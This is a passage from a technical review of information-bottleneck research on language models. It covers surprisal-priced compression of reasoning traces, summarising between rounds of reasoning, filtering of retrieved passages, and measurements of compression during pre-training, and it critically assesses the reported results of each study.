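| DLER-7B | 54.4% / 2,468 | 54.5% / 2,076 | 52.9% / 1,640 | – | 51.6% / 1,847 |

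The milder setting raised the average for all four models, though by only 0.1 points for DLER-7B. Stronger compression hurt some of them. The larger prior halved DeepScaleR's traces with almost no loss, but it lowered DLER-1.5B's average by 1.5 points while shortening its traces by 39%. DLER-7B also lost 1.5 points when the stronger weight shortened its traces by a third.

Nemotron's gain of 2.3 points comes mostly from OlympiadBench, where its score rose from 43.8% to 52.7%. On the other four tests, the milder setting raised the average by 0.7 points, and the stronger weight and the larger prior both lowered it by a similar amount.

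The larger prior compresses more, which is surprising. A better language model assigns higher probability to ordinary text, so its total penalty should be lower at the same weight. Massoli and colleagues argue that the larger model detects redundancy better. The division in GRPO may also contribute, since it gives differences between traces more influence than the total penalty.

Short traces help most when the user limits the number of tokens. With at most 2,000 tokens per answer, DLER-1.5B solved 11% of the AIME24 problems on the first try, and the version trained with the larger prior solved 21%. The prior adds no computation after training, and even the largest prior lengthened a training step by only about 10%.

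### Science, general knowledge and code

All of the training questions were mathematical. The next table gives averages over GPQA Diamond (graduate science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and LiveCodeBench (programming):

| Model | Original | Milder | Stronger | Larger prior | L1-Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 31.5% / 8,044 | 32.9% / 6,089 | 31.6% / 5,937 | 32.6% / 4,816 | 31.9% / 3,326 |
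| Nemotron-1.5B | 33.1% / 18,603 | 33.5% / 18,655 | 33.5% / 16,943 | 33.7% / 16,615 | 33.4% / 18,514 |
| DLER-1.5B | 33.5% / 3,571 | 33.1% / 3,460 | 32.8% / 3,342 | 31.3% / 2,791 | 31.8% / 3,308 |
| DLER-7B | 48.2% / 3,371 | 48.3% / 2,873 | 47.5% / 2,567 | – | 46.6% / 2,706 |

Compression did the most harm to DLER-1.5B on graduate science, where accuracy fell from 40.9% to 39.4% at the milder setting and to 36.7% with the larger prior.

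The length penalty looks much better here than it did on mathematics. It cut DeepScaleR's traces by 59% and slightly raised the average score. On programming, the score was 17.5% with the length penalty, using about 4,600 tokens, and 17.4% with the larger prior, using about 9,500.

### Surprisal against length

Comparing a trained model with the original leaves open whether the price or the extra training helped. Massoli and colleagues therefore trained two of the models with a uniform prior, tuned the settings, and picked the version whose traces were closest in length to those from the milder surprisal price. These averages cover GPQA Diamond and four of the mathematics tests:

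| Model | Uniform prior | Surprisal price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 46.0% / 5,224 tokens | 49.9% / 5,113 tokens |
| DLER-1.5B | 47.0% / 2,813 tokens | 48.6% / 2,789 tokens |

This is a better control than most studies of the bottleneck in language models have, because the two versions differ mainly in how they penalise each token. The surprisal penalty did better on all five tests for both models. Extra training alone does not seem to explain DeepScaleR's gain, since the weakest uniform penalty, which hardly shortened its traces, left it slightly below the original model.

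However, the uniform prior may be a weak baseline. On graduate science, one DeepScaleR version lost about four points although its traces were only 3% shorter, so something other than the shortening must have hurt it. Massoli and colleagues also quote published results for LAPO-I, a length-adaptive method. On the three tests that both studies used, LAPO-I raised DeepScaleR's average score by 1.6 points and shortened its traces by 37%, while the milder surprisal penalty raised the average by 1.5 points and shortened traces by 23%. Each study measured the gain against its own score for the original model.

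The surprisal penalty changes what the traces contain. Massoli and colleagues counted phrases such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "Another approach" in 1,432 pairs of traces. Compared with the most accurate version trained with a uniform penalty, the milder surprisal penalty reduced these phrases from 12.2 to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens on DeepScaleR and from 10.6 to 5.3 on DLER-1.5B. But a stronger surprisal penalty did not always remove more of them. DeepScaleR traces had 42 per trace with the stronger penalty and 34 with the milder one.

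### Are the shorter traces readable?

Massoli and colleagues say that their method preserves fluency and logic, but they support this only with three worked examples. They report no reader ratings or automatic measure of readability.

In one example, the model is given 912,673 as the cube of a two-digit number and has to add that number's two digits. The original model tries 98, finds that its cube is too large, tries 97, and then checks the result again, using 965 tokens. The trained model uses 210. It writes that the cube root is approximately 97, since 97³ is 912,673, and adds 9 and 7. The shorter trace is easier to read, and a reader can verify it, but it no longer shows how the model found 97.

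In another example, the original model restates the drawing code supplied with a triangle and then calculates the missing side. The trained model identifies the right angle from the code without restating it, then uses the fact that the sine of one acute angle equals the cosine of the other. Examples like these show that a compressed trace can be clear and even elegant, but they don't show how often this happens.

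### Summaries between rounds of reasoning

Another way to save computation is to let a model reason at length but discard most of what it wrote along the way. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to work in rounds. In each round the model reads the question and its latest summary, but not its earlier reasoning. It then reasons further and either answers or writes a new summary.

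This saves time because the cost of attention grows with the square of the length of the text. With n rounds of ℓ reasoning tokens and summaries of m tokens, the cost relative to one long trace is roughly

(ℓ + 2m)² / (n·ℓ²)

For four rounds of 6,000 tokens with summaries of 1,000, that is 44%.

Training has two stages. The model first imitates about 114,000 existing traces, which Yan and colleagues cut into segments and for which another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers. In one version the reward for a correct answer also depends on the number of rounds n:

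1 − ((n − 1)/5)²

The reward for a correct answer is 1 if it takes one round, 0.84 if it takes three and 0.36 if it takes five, while a wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is.

The table gives averages over MATH500, AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA Diamond for a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long trace, imitation only | 41.7% | 12,100 | 111 |
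| One long trace, reinforcement learning | 47.3% | 14,450 | 149 |
| Rounds, imitation only | 44.1% | 14,240 | 78 |
| Rounds, reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 20,020 | 100 |
| Rounds, also rewarded for few rounds | 50.6% | 10,660 | 48 |

The most accurate version generated more text than the others. Part of its lead may come from a larger token limit, since in testing a single trace could use 32,000 tokens, while the rounds could use ten lots of 8,000. The last version still scored higher than the single trace while generating less text. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored slightly lower than the single trace (56.7% against 57.1%) but took 71% less time.

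### Can supervised learning find a good summary?

Yan and colleagues use the bottleneck to explain why imitation is not enough. They define the best summary S of the reasoning so far, R, as the one that minimises

I(S;R|Q) − β·I(S;A|Q)

Here Q is the question, A records whether the final answer is correct, and β multiplies the prediction term. They argue that supervised learning cannot optimise this objective, because the imitation loss does not depend on A. The example summaries came from a model that did not know whether the reasoning would succeed.

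The argument shows that the two objectives differ, but not that imitation leads to poor summaries. In an ordinary bottleneck, the encoder doesn't receive the target either, yet its output can still be informative about the target. If the example summaries were ideal, a model that imitated them perfectly would write ideal summaries. Supervised learning would also depend on A if the training set kept only examples that led to correct answers. The proposition therefore applies only to supervised learning on a fixed set of examples chosen without regard to whether they led to correct answers.

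Reinforcement learning doesn't optimise the objective either. The reward is highest when every summary leads to success, but A is then constant, so the summaries carry no information about it. The reward also has no compression term. It can penalise extra rounds, but not the information in a summary or even its length.

Yan and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that a summary that suits one model may not suit another. To test this, they replaced the model's own summaries with new ones from Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

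| Training | AIME24, own summaries | AIME24, replaced summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.9% | 48.4% |

The pattern was the same on two other mathematics tests. After imitation, the model still wrote worse summaries than the model it had copied, which suggests that better imitation could have helped. After reinforcement learning, its own summaries worked better for it. But even with Qwen's summaries in both stages, accuracy rose by 16 points, about three quarters of the full 21.5-point gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better reasoning within each round, not better compression between rounds.

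Letting the trained model choose when to summarise had a similarly small effect. Forcing it to stop and summarise every 5,000 tokens lowered its AIME24 score from 50.9% to 48.4%.

### Filtering retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Much of the retrieved text is irrelevant, so developers add a filter to shorten it. *An Information Bottleneck Perspective for Effective Noise Filtering on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the bottleneck to this task. The filter is meant to keep as much information as possible about the correct output and as little as possible about the passages.

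Zhu and colleagues report better answers on several question-answering datasets with extracts 2.5% as long as the retrieved text. When the target is the correct answer, the ideal extract is the answer itself, so a filter that removes this much text may be doing much of the question answering. A useful comparison would be a system in which the filter model answers the question directly.

*QUITO-X* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same two terms but fixes the share of words to keep, then drops the compression term as a constant. Fixing the number of words makes that term constant only under a uniform prior. Ten rare names can carry far more information than ten common words, so *QUITO-X* limits the length of the text rather than the information in it.

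QUITO-X, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, uses attention to decide which words to keep. Ideally it would measure how much information each word adds about the answer, given the words before it, but this can't be computed without the answer. A small model, FLAN-T5 with 60 million parameters, reads the passage and the question, and each word's score is the attention it receives as the model begins its reply. The method then smooths the scores so that it also keeps the neighbours of important words.

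They chose this measure because it worked best in their tests, and do not prove that it approximates mutual information. The two can differ. If a passage states the answer twice, the second statement adds no information but may receive just as much attention.

The results are nevertheless good. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, the chatbot Llama-3 answered 93.1% of questions correctly with the full text and 6.8% with none:

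| Filter | Half of the text | A quarter of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Context | 81.3% | 59.3% |
| LLMLingua2 | 82.6% | 65.5% |
| QUITO | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| QUITO-X | 90.2% | 86.8% |

QUITO, the next-best filter, also ranks words by attention but does not use the bottleneck. The gap between QUITO and the best filter could come from the different scoring model or the smoothing. LLMLingua2 has another disadvantage because it removes words without using the question.

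### Which words are worth removing?

Filters such as Selective Context remove the most predictable words, as measured by a language model. *RAGOCR* (2026) similarly describes LongLLMLingua as a method that prunes tokens with little information. Penalising words by their surprisal seems to do the opposite, because predictable words receive the smallest penalty.

One approach penalises the number of tokens and the other penalises information. A reader can often guess a missing predictable word, so removing it saves a whole token and loses little information. Predictable words are therefore the best ones to cut under a token penalty, but cutting them barely reduces an information penalty. Users of language models generally pay for tokens and wait for responses, which is a reason to check any method that penalises information against a simple token count.

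Wang, Huang and colleagues show how removing predictable words can lead a chatbot to a wrong answer. In a story about a kitten that lives in a barn near a farmhouse, LLMLingua2 kept many of the nouns but broke up the phrases that connected them, and the chatbot answered that the kitten lived on a farm. When QUITO-X kept "barn near farm house", the chatbot answered correctly.

### Later filters

Some recent work keeps the link to the bottleneck. *FOCUS* (2026) shortens the history of an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. It scores each part of the history by how much information about future events would be lost if only that part were removed, then keeps the highest-scoring parts that fit a budget. The paper proves that this maximises information about the future, up to a limited error, if the parts do not interact too strongly. Repeated information can violate this condition.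 If a password appears twice, removing either copy alone loses nothing, so both score zero and the method could delete both.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) estimates how much information a summary keeps about a document, given the question. Summaries by larger models kept more information, both in total and per token, though on a set of financial questions the total stopped rising at 3 billion parameters. The study treats more information about the document as better, whereas the information bottleneck penalises it. The two agree only if the extra information helps to answer the question.

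Other filters don't use mutual information. *EnComp* (2026) keeps the sentences that help with the question, with the aim of making the text much shorter. *StitchRAG* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each passage is useful and keeps more text from the passages rated highly, assuming that each additional part of a passage adds less than the one before. *Atomic Information Flow* (2026) represents a system's tools as a network and hides the output of tools that are unlikely to affect the answer.

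According to *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), a filter called RECOMP shortens retrieved text to about 6% of its length with little loss, and can return nothing when the documents do not help. Like QUITO-X, RECOMP needs the question first, so the system has to filter the text again for every new question. A filter that works without the question can process each document just once, but it has to predict what information future questions will need.

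It is hard to say whether the bottleneck has produced better filters than these simpler goals. Feldman and Artzi (2025) point out in *No Mean Feat* that inconsistent evaluations and baselines make progress in compression difficult to measure. They studied a related technique that replaces text with a shorter list of vectors, and found that averaging groups of vectors clearly beat a widely used method that trains special tokens to hold the compressed text.

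## Measuring compression in ordinary trained models

The methods in the previous sections add a bottleneck in the hope that keeping less information about the input will help a model do better on new inputs. If that is right, ordinary models that compress more should also generalise better. Researchers have looked for this link since 2017, first in tiny networks and more recently in language models with billions of parameters. Large models go through a phase that looks like compression, and those that seem to store less irrelevant information score somewhat higher on benchmarks. But the measurements depend heavily on the estimator, and two experiments that imposed compression during training had opposite results.

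### The information plane

Researchers usually track compression on a graph called the information plane. The horizontal axis shows I(X;Z), the information a layer keeps about the input, and the vertical axis shows I(Z;Y), the information it keeps about the target. Each layer is a point that moves during training. It moves up when the layer gains information about the target and left when it compresses the input.

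Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby traced such paths in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small networks, with at most 12 neurons per layer, to give a yes-or-no label to patterns of 12 binary inputs. Only 4,096 such patterns exist, so they could run all of them through each network. They sorted every neuron's output into 30 equal intervals, or bins, and calculated the information from how often each combination of bins occurred.

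The paths had two phases. During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase, compression, to the randomness of gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples. They believed compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. But in their own experiments, networks trained on only 5% of the patterns also lost much of their information about the label during the compression phase, which fits this explanation badly.

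### Compression or clustering?

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested these claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* and found that none holds in general. Whether a compression phase appeared depended mostly on the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its output. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, which flattens at −1 and 1. With 30 bins, the top bin covers outputs from 0.93 to 1, so every total input above about 1.7 lands in it. As the weights grow during training, more outputs fall into the outermost bins and the estimated information decreases. The common ReLU function has no upper limit, and networks that used it did not show a compression phase.

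Saxe and colleagues also observed the compression phase when every update used the whole dataset, which rules out batch noise as the cause. In the 2019 journal version, they report that networks discard irrelevant parts of the input while learning the task, not in a later phase. The total information about the input can keep rising during this process.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the falls in the earlier graphs came from the binning. In a network without noise, the true mutual information with the 4,096 patterns stays at 12 bits for almost any weights. With small enough bins, the estimates approached 12 bits.

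Goldfeld and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron to get a quantity that can change. Moderate noise hardly affected accuracy, with errors on a set of handwritten digits rising from 50 to 51. Some of these noisy networks compressed when the representations of inputs from the same class moved together into clusters, which the noise then blurred. The binned estimates for ordinary networks also tracked this clustering, so the early experiments had measured a real change in the geometry of the representation, not a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also provide evidence that compression may not cause generalisation.

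### A guarantee and a mixed record

The strongest theoretical support for the principle came from Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* They proved that the gap between a network's error on training data and its error on new data is at most roughly

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples. The first term is the information a layer keeps about the input beyond the label. The second is the information the encoder's weights φ contain about the training set S. IBRO's theorem adapts this result.

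The second term matters because a network can compress every input heavily and still memorise its training set in its weights. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a network can generalise without compressing.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, looked for the link in 375 trained networks. The networks' neurons output only 0 or 1, which keeps the information finite without added noise, but an estimate from 10,000 images is still reliable only for layers of up to about ten neurons. In a much wider layer, almost every image can produce a different pattern of outputs, and the estimate stays near log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, however much larger the true value is.

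In a large majority of experiments, the layer compressed its input, ending training with at least a quarter less information about it than at its peak. Nothnagel and Geiger list 19 combinations of dataset, network and layer. Less information about the input went with significantly higher accuracy in four of them and significantly lower accuracy in 12, though two of those 12 involve layers too wide for a reliable estimate. One explanation they offer is that a layer can compress by losing useful information as well as irrelevant information.

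### Estimating entropy in a large model

Ten binary neurons are a long way from a language model. The largest OLMo2 model, for example, has 5,120 coordinates in each hidden representation. To handle vectors of this size, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues use a method called soft-entropy estimation in *Learning is Forgetting*:

1. Scale each hidden representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
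2. Pick 100 random reference points on the sphere of all such vectors.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the vector and each reference point. Divide the similarities by a small temperature, exponentiate them and rescale them to add up to 1. The vector now has 100 weights, with the largest on the nearest points.
4. Average the weights over all tokens in the sample, and compute the entropy of the result. Divide by log 100 to get a number between 0 and 1, and average over the model's layers.
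5. Repeat step 4 using only the tokens that share a label x, such as all occurrences of the word "bank". Do this for every label.

The estimated information is then

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x)·H(Z|x)

Suppose, for example, that there are two reference points and two equally common words, and the model gives each word its own fixed vector. If one vector has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the reference points and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy for each word is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. The true mutual information is 1 bit, because the vector always identifies the word. If the vectors move closer together, so that the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 for one word and the reverse for the other, the estimate drops to 0.03 bits, even though the vectors still identify the words perfectly.

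Soft entropy, like binning, therefore depends on how far apart the vectors are. The highest value Conklin and colleagues report for information about the current token is 0.15, or about 1 bit out of a maximum of 6.6. The early layers of a language model almost certainly contain far more than that, since the model starts from a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. Conklin and colleagues use the estimates to compare models on the same text and do not claim to measure the true entropy.

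### Short sequences instead of full contexts

Step 5 needs many tokens with the same label. A language model's input at any point is all the text so far, but most long stretches of text occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues use only the last one to four tokens as the label X.

They shorten the target in the same way. During training, a token's hidden representation also influences the predictions for later tokens, so they treat all the text that follows as the target and keep only its first one to four tokens. With a length of one, X is the current token and Y is the next.

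To summarise a model in a single number, they divide one estimate by the other:

optimality = I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z)

A ratio of 1 would mean that every bit kept about the input is also a bit about the target.

### Two phases in OLMo2

The developers of OLMo2, a family of open models, released versions saved during pre-training. Conklin and colleagues ran these versions on 10,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the input and the target rose at first. Later, as the prediction loss levelled off, information about the input fell and the ratio moved towards 1. The same two phases appeared with two other text collections and with 50 reference points instead of 100, although the exact values changed.

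With a length of one token, the second phase went much as the theory predicts. The model lost information about the input but kept roughly the same amount about the target. With three or four tokens, it lost information about both, although in theory it should keep what is relevant to the target. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the text before and after a given point comes from the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without the other.

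The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path to the 7-billion one. The 1-billion version completed the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from a ratio of 1. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters have difficulty compressing, but only one OLMo2 model is that small. Among the older Pythia models, by contrast, the 1.4-billion version compressed, while the 6.9-billion version was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. The amount of training data relative to model size may therefore matter more than size alone.

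Smaller studies of language models also found compression, though its timing varied. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a general trend towards compression in models that fill in missing words, interrupted by a memorisation phase while they learned syntax. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes rapid fitting and then slow, weaker compression during the fine-tuning of BERT. In the same study, the results for an image classifier depended on the estimator, and one common method showed no recognisable bottleneck pattern.

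### Is a ratio near 1 optimal?

Conklin and colleagues say that pre-training produces models close to optimal compression. They judge this against the line where I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Z). No summary Z of the input X can lie above this line, and they acknowledge in a footnote that in most cases none can reach it.

The noisy version of the four-prompt example, in which the target matches the topic only nine times in ten, shows how large the difference can be. An exact copy of the topic has a ratio of 0.53, although it contains everything the prompt can reveal about the target. Vaguer summaries have higher ratios, but never above 0.64. The next word in a text is also uncertain, so the true limit for a language model should lie below the line too.

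One can compute the true limit by repeating the updates that Tishby and colleagues described in 1999. Conklin and colleagues did this for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, but the updates did not converge for larger ones. They therefore assumed that the limit follows the straight line until a summary holds all the available information about the target. This is correct when the input fully determines the target, but *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* states that the limit curves throughout when the target is uncertain.

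Shortening the context also creates a problem, because the rule that I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z) applies only if X is the model's whole input. For example, a passage might alternate between two words picked independently at random, such as "lamp river lamp river". At "river", a vector that stored only the previous word would predict the next word perfectly but contain no information about the current one, so the ratio would have no upper limit. In some of the four-token estimates, I(Z;Y) does appear to exceed I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise, since few four-token sequences occur often enough to measure well.

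Rare sequences can also push the ratio towards 1 by themselves. If a sequence occurs once, its entropy in step 5 is the entropy of a single vector's weights. If every sequence before and after each token occurred only once, the two estimates would be identical and the ratio would be exactly 1, even for an untrained model. This might partly explain why models look closer to optimal with longer contexts. The effect should be weaker for sequences of up to three tokens, for which the estimates begin to settle after about 5,000 samples.

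Finally, the ratio does not measure how much information a representation contains. A representation with 0.010 bits about the input and 0.009 about the target scores 0.9, while one with 10 bits about the input and 8 about the target scores only 0.8. The change in the ratio during training is better evidence than its closeness to 1, because the text and the estimator stay the same throughout.

### Benchmark scores and preference information

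Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models from six families. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between each model's estimates and its average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The first three rows use single tokens:

| Estimate | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
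| Information about the target | 0.08 |
| Ratio of target to input information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Better models tended to keep less information about the current token and to have a higher ratio, even though both were estimated on general web text rather than on the benchmarks. The link did not hold for every ability, since the ratio's correlation with scores on the instruction-following test was only 0.07.

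Preference information measures how far a model's hidden representations for preferred responses differ from those for rejected ones. It uses the same estimator, applied to pairs of responses ranked by people, like those used to train reward models. The correlation of 0.76 is the strongest in the study, but it is with information the model keeps about a useful label, so it has no direct bearing on compression. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred responses in this dataset are often more relevant or correct. A model that is good at recognising correct answers should do well on benchmarks.

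The correlations with compression do not show that adding compression would improve a model. A developer with better data and a longer training run may get both a higher ratio and higher scores. Conklin and colleagues adjust some correlations for the number of parameters, but not for the training data. Models of the same family also share much of their design, so the 47 results are not independent. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop pre-training or which saved version to keep, but leave testing this to later work.

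### Adding compression to pre-training

Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, did intervene in training. The argument starts from a theorem that limits the gap between training and test error to roughly

log N · 2^(α·H(R)) / √N

where N is the number of training examples, H(R) is the entropy of the layer with the lowest entropy, and α is a number of at least 1. Yu concludes that lower entropy should improve generalisation, just as more data does.

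The theorem gives weak support for this. Its proof chooses α so that 2^(α·H(R)) is at least the number of distinct values a representation can take. If training lowers the entropy without removing any of those values, α has to rise and the bound may not improve. The bound is also very loose. With 0.73 billion examples and α = 1, and ignoring the hidden constants, it drops below 1 only if the entropy is under about 10 bits, which is enough to distinguish roughly a thousand equally likely contexts.

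The experiments use a different quantity, matrix-based entropy. Put the hidden representations of a passage's tokens in the rows of a matrix R, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of RRᵀ, each divided by their sum. Then

S = 1/(1 − α) · log Σ λᵢ^α

This α is a setting of the measure and is unrelated to the α in the theorem. The result indicates how many directions the vectors spread over. It is zero if they all lie along one line and 2 bits if they spread evenly over four directions. A hundred vectors of different lengths along one line would score zero, even though each could identify a different token. The penalty therefore favours representations with few dimensions, which need not contain less information.

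During ordinary training of a 12-layer GPT model, matrix-based entropy fell overall. Yu also compared the direction of the update that would reduce the prediction loss with that of the update that would reduce the entropy. The two updates alternated between agreement and conflict at irregular intervals. Yu calls these alternations memorisation–compression cycles and compares them to waking and sleep. They differ from the single switch between phases in the earlier work.

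A constant penalty on entropy made the representations collapse and the predictions worse. Yu's method, Gated Phase Transition or GAPT, therefore imposes the penalty only part of the time:

1. Train on the prediction loss alone until it stops improving.
2. Add the entropy penalty. Continue until the entropy stops falling or the prediction loss rises too far above its best value in this phase.
3. Return to step 1.

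Yu trained the GPT model on 0.73 billion tokens of web text with and without GAPT. The loss on unseen text was 3.31 without it and 3.15 with it, a fall in perplexity from about 27 to 23. Matrix-based entropy in the eight penalised layers was 70.5% lower on average, though the paper's abstract gives 50%. The improvement in loss is sizeable for a small model, but Yu reports no repeat runs and no larger models. The only baseline is ordinary training, so it is unclear whether a different penalty on the same on-and-off schedule would have done as well.

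In a second experiment, GPT-2 was trained to multiply numbers of one to three digits and tested on numbers of four to six digits. GAPT lowered the loss on the longer numbers from 4.33 to 2.82. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a model that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a loss of about 2.30, so neither version seems to have learned to multiply longer numbers. GAPT mainly made the model less confident in its wrong answers. Yu also says results on the longer numbers varied between training runs.

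In a third experiment, a small network learned two conflicting tasks. GAPT nearly doubled the separation between the two tasks' representations compared with ordinary mixed training, but the error on both tasks stayed at 0.03. No one appears to have independently replicated any of these results.

### Low rank as a result of generalisation

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested cause and effect more carefully, in much smaller networks. In grokking, a network memorises its training data and learns to generalise only much later. Their main task was addition modulo 97, where the sum starts again from zero at 97. They measured the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. Yu's measure is similar but describes the hidden representations instead of the weights.

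A one-layer transformer memorised its training examples within 250 steps and began to generalise between step 6,500 and step 21,000, depending on the run. Compression, measured as the fall in the effective rank of one key matrix, was fastest about 900 steps after generalisation began, regardless of when it began. The rank fell by about 60% in networks that generalised and by 15% to 23% in those that only memorised.

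Mehendale and Chopra then limited the rank from the start of training. If low rank caused generalisation, this should have made it happen earlier. Limits on the same matrix never did this on average, even though they left more directions than the final solution needed. Limiting the rank of the matrix that stores the token vectors stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising at all.

To limit the rank, the researchers wrote the matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which itself changes how a network learns. They therefore compared each limited network with one whose matrix was also a product but had full rank. A comparison with the ordinary network would have made low rank falsely appear to speed up generalisation.
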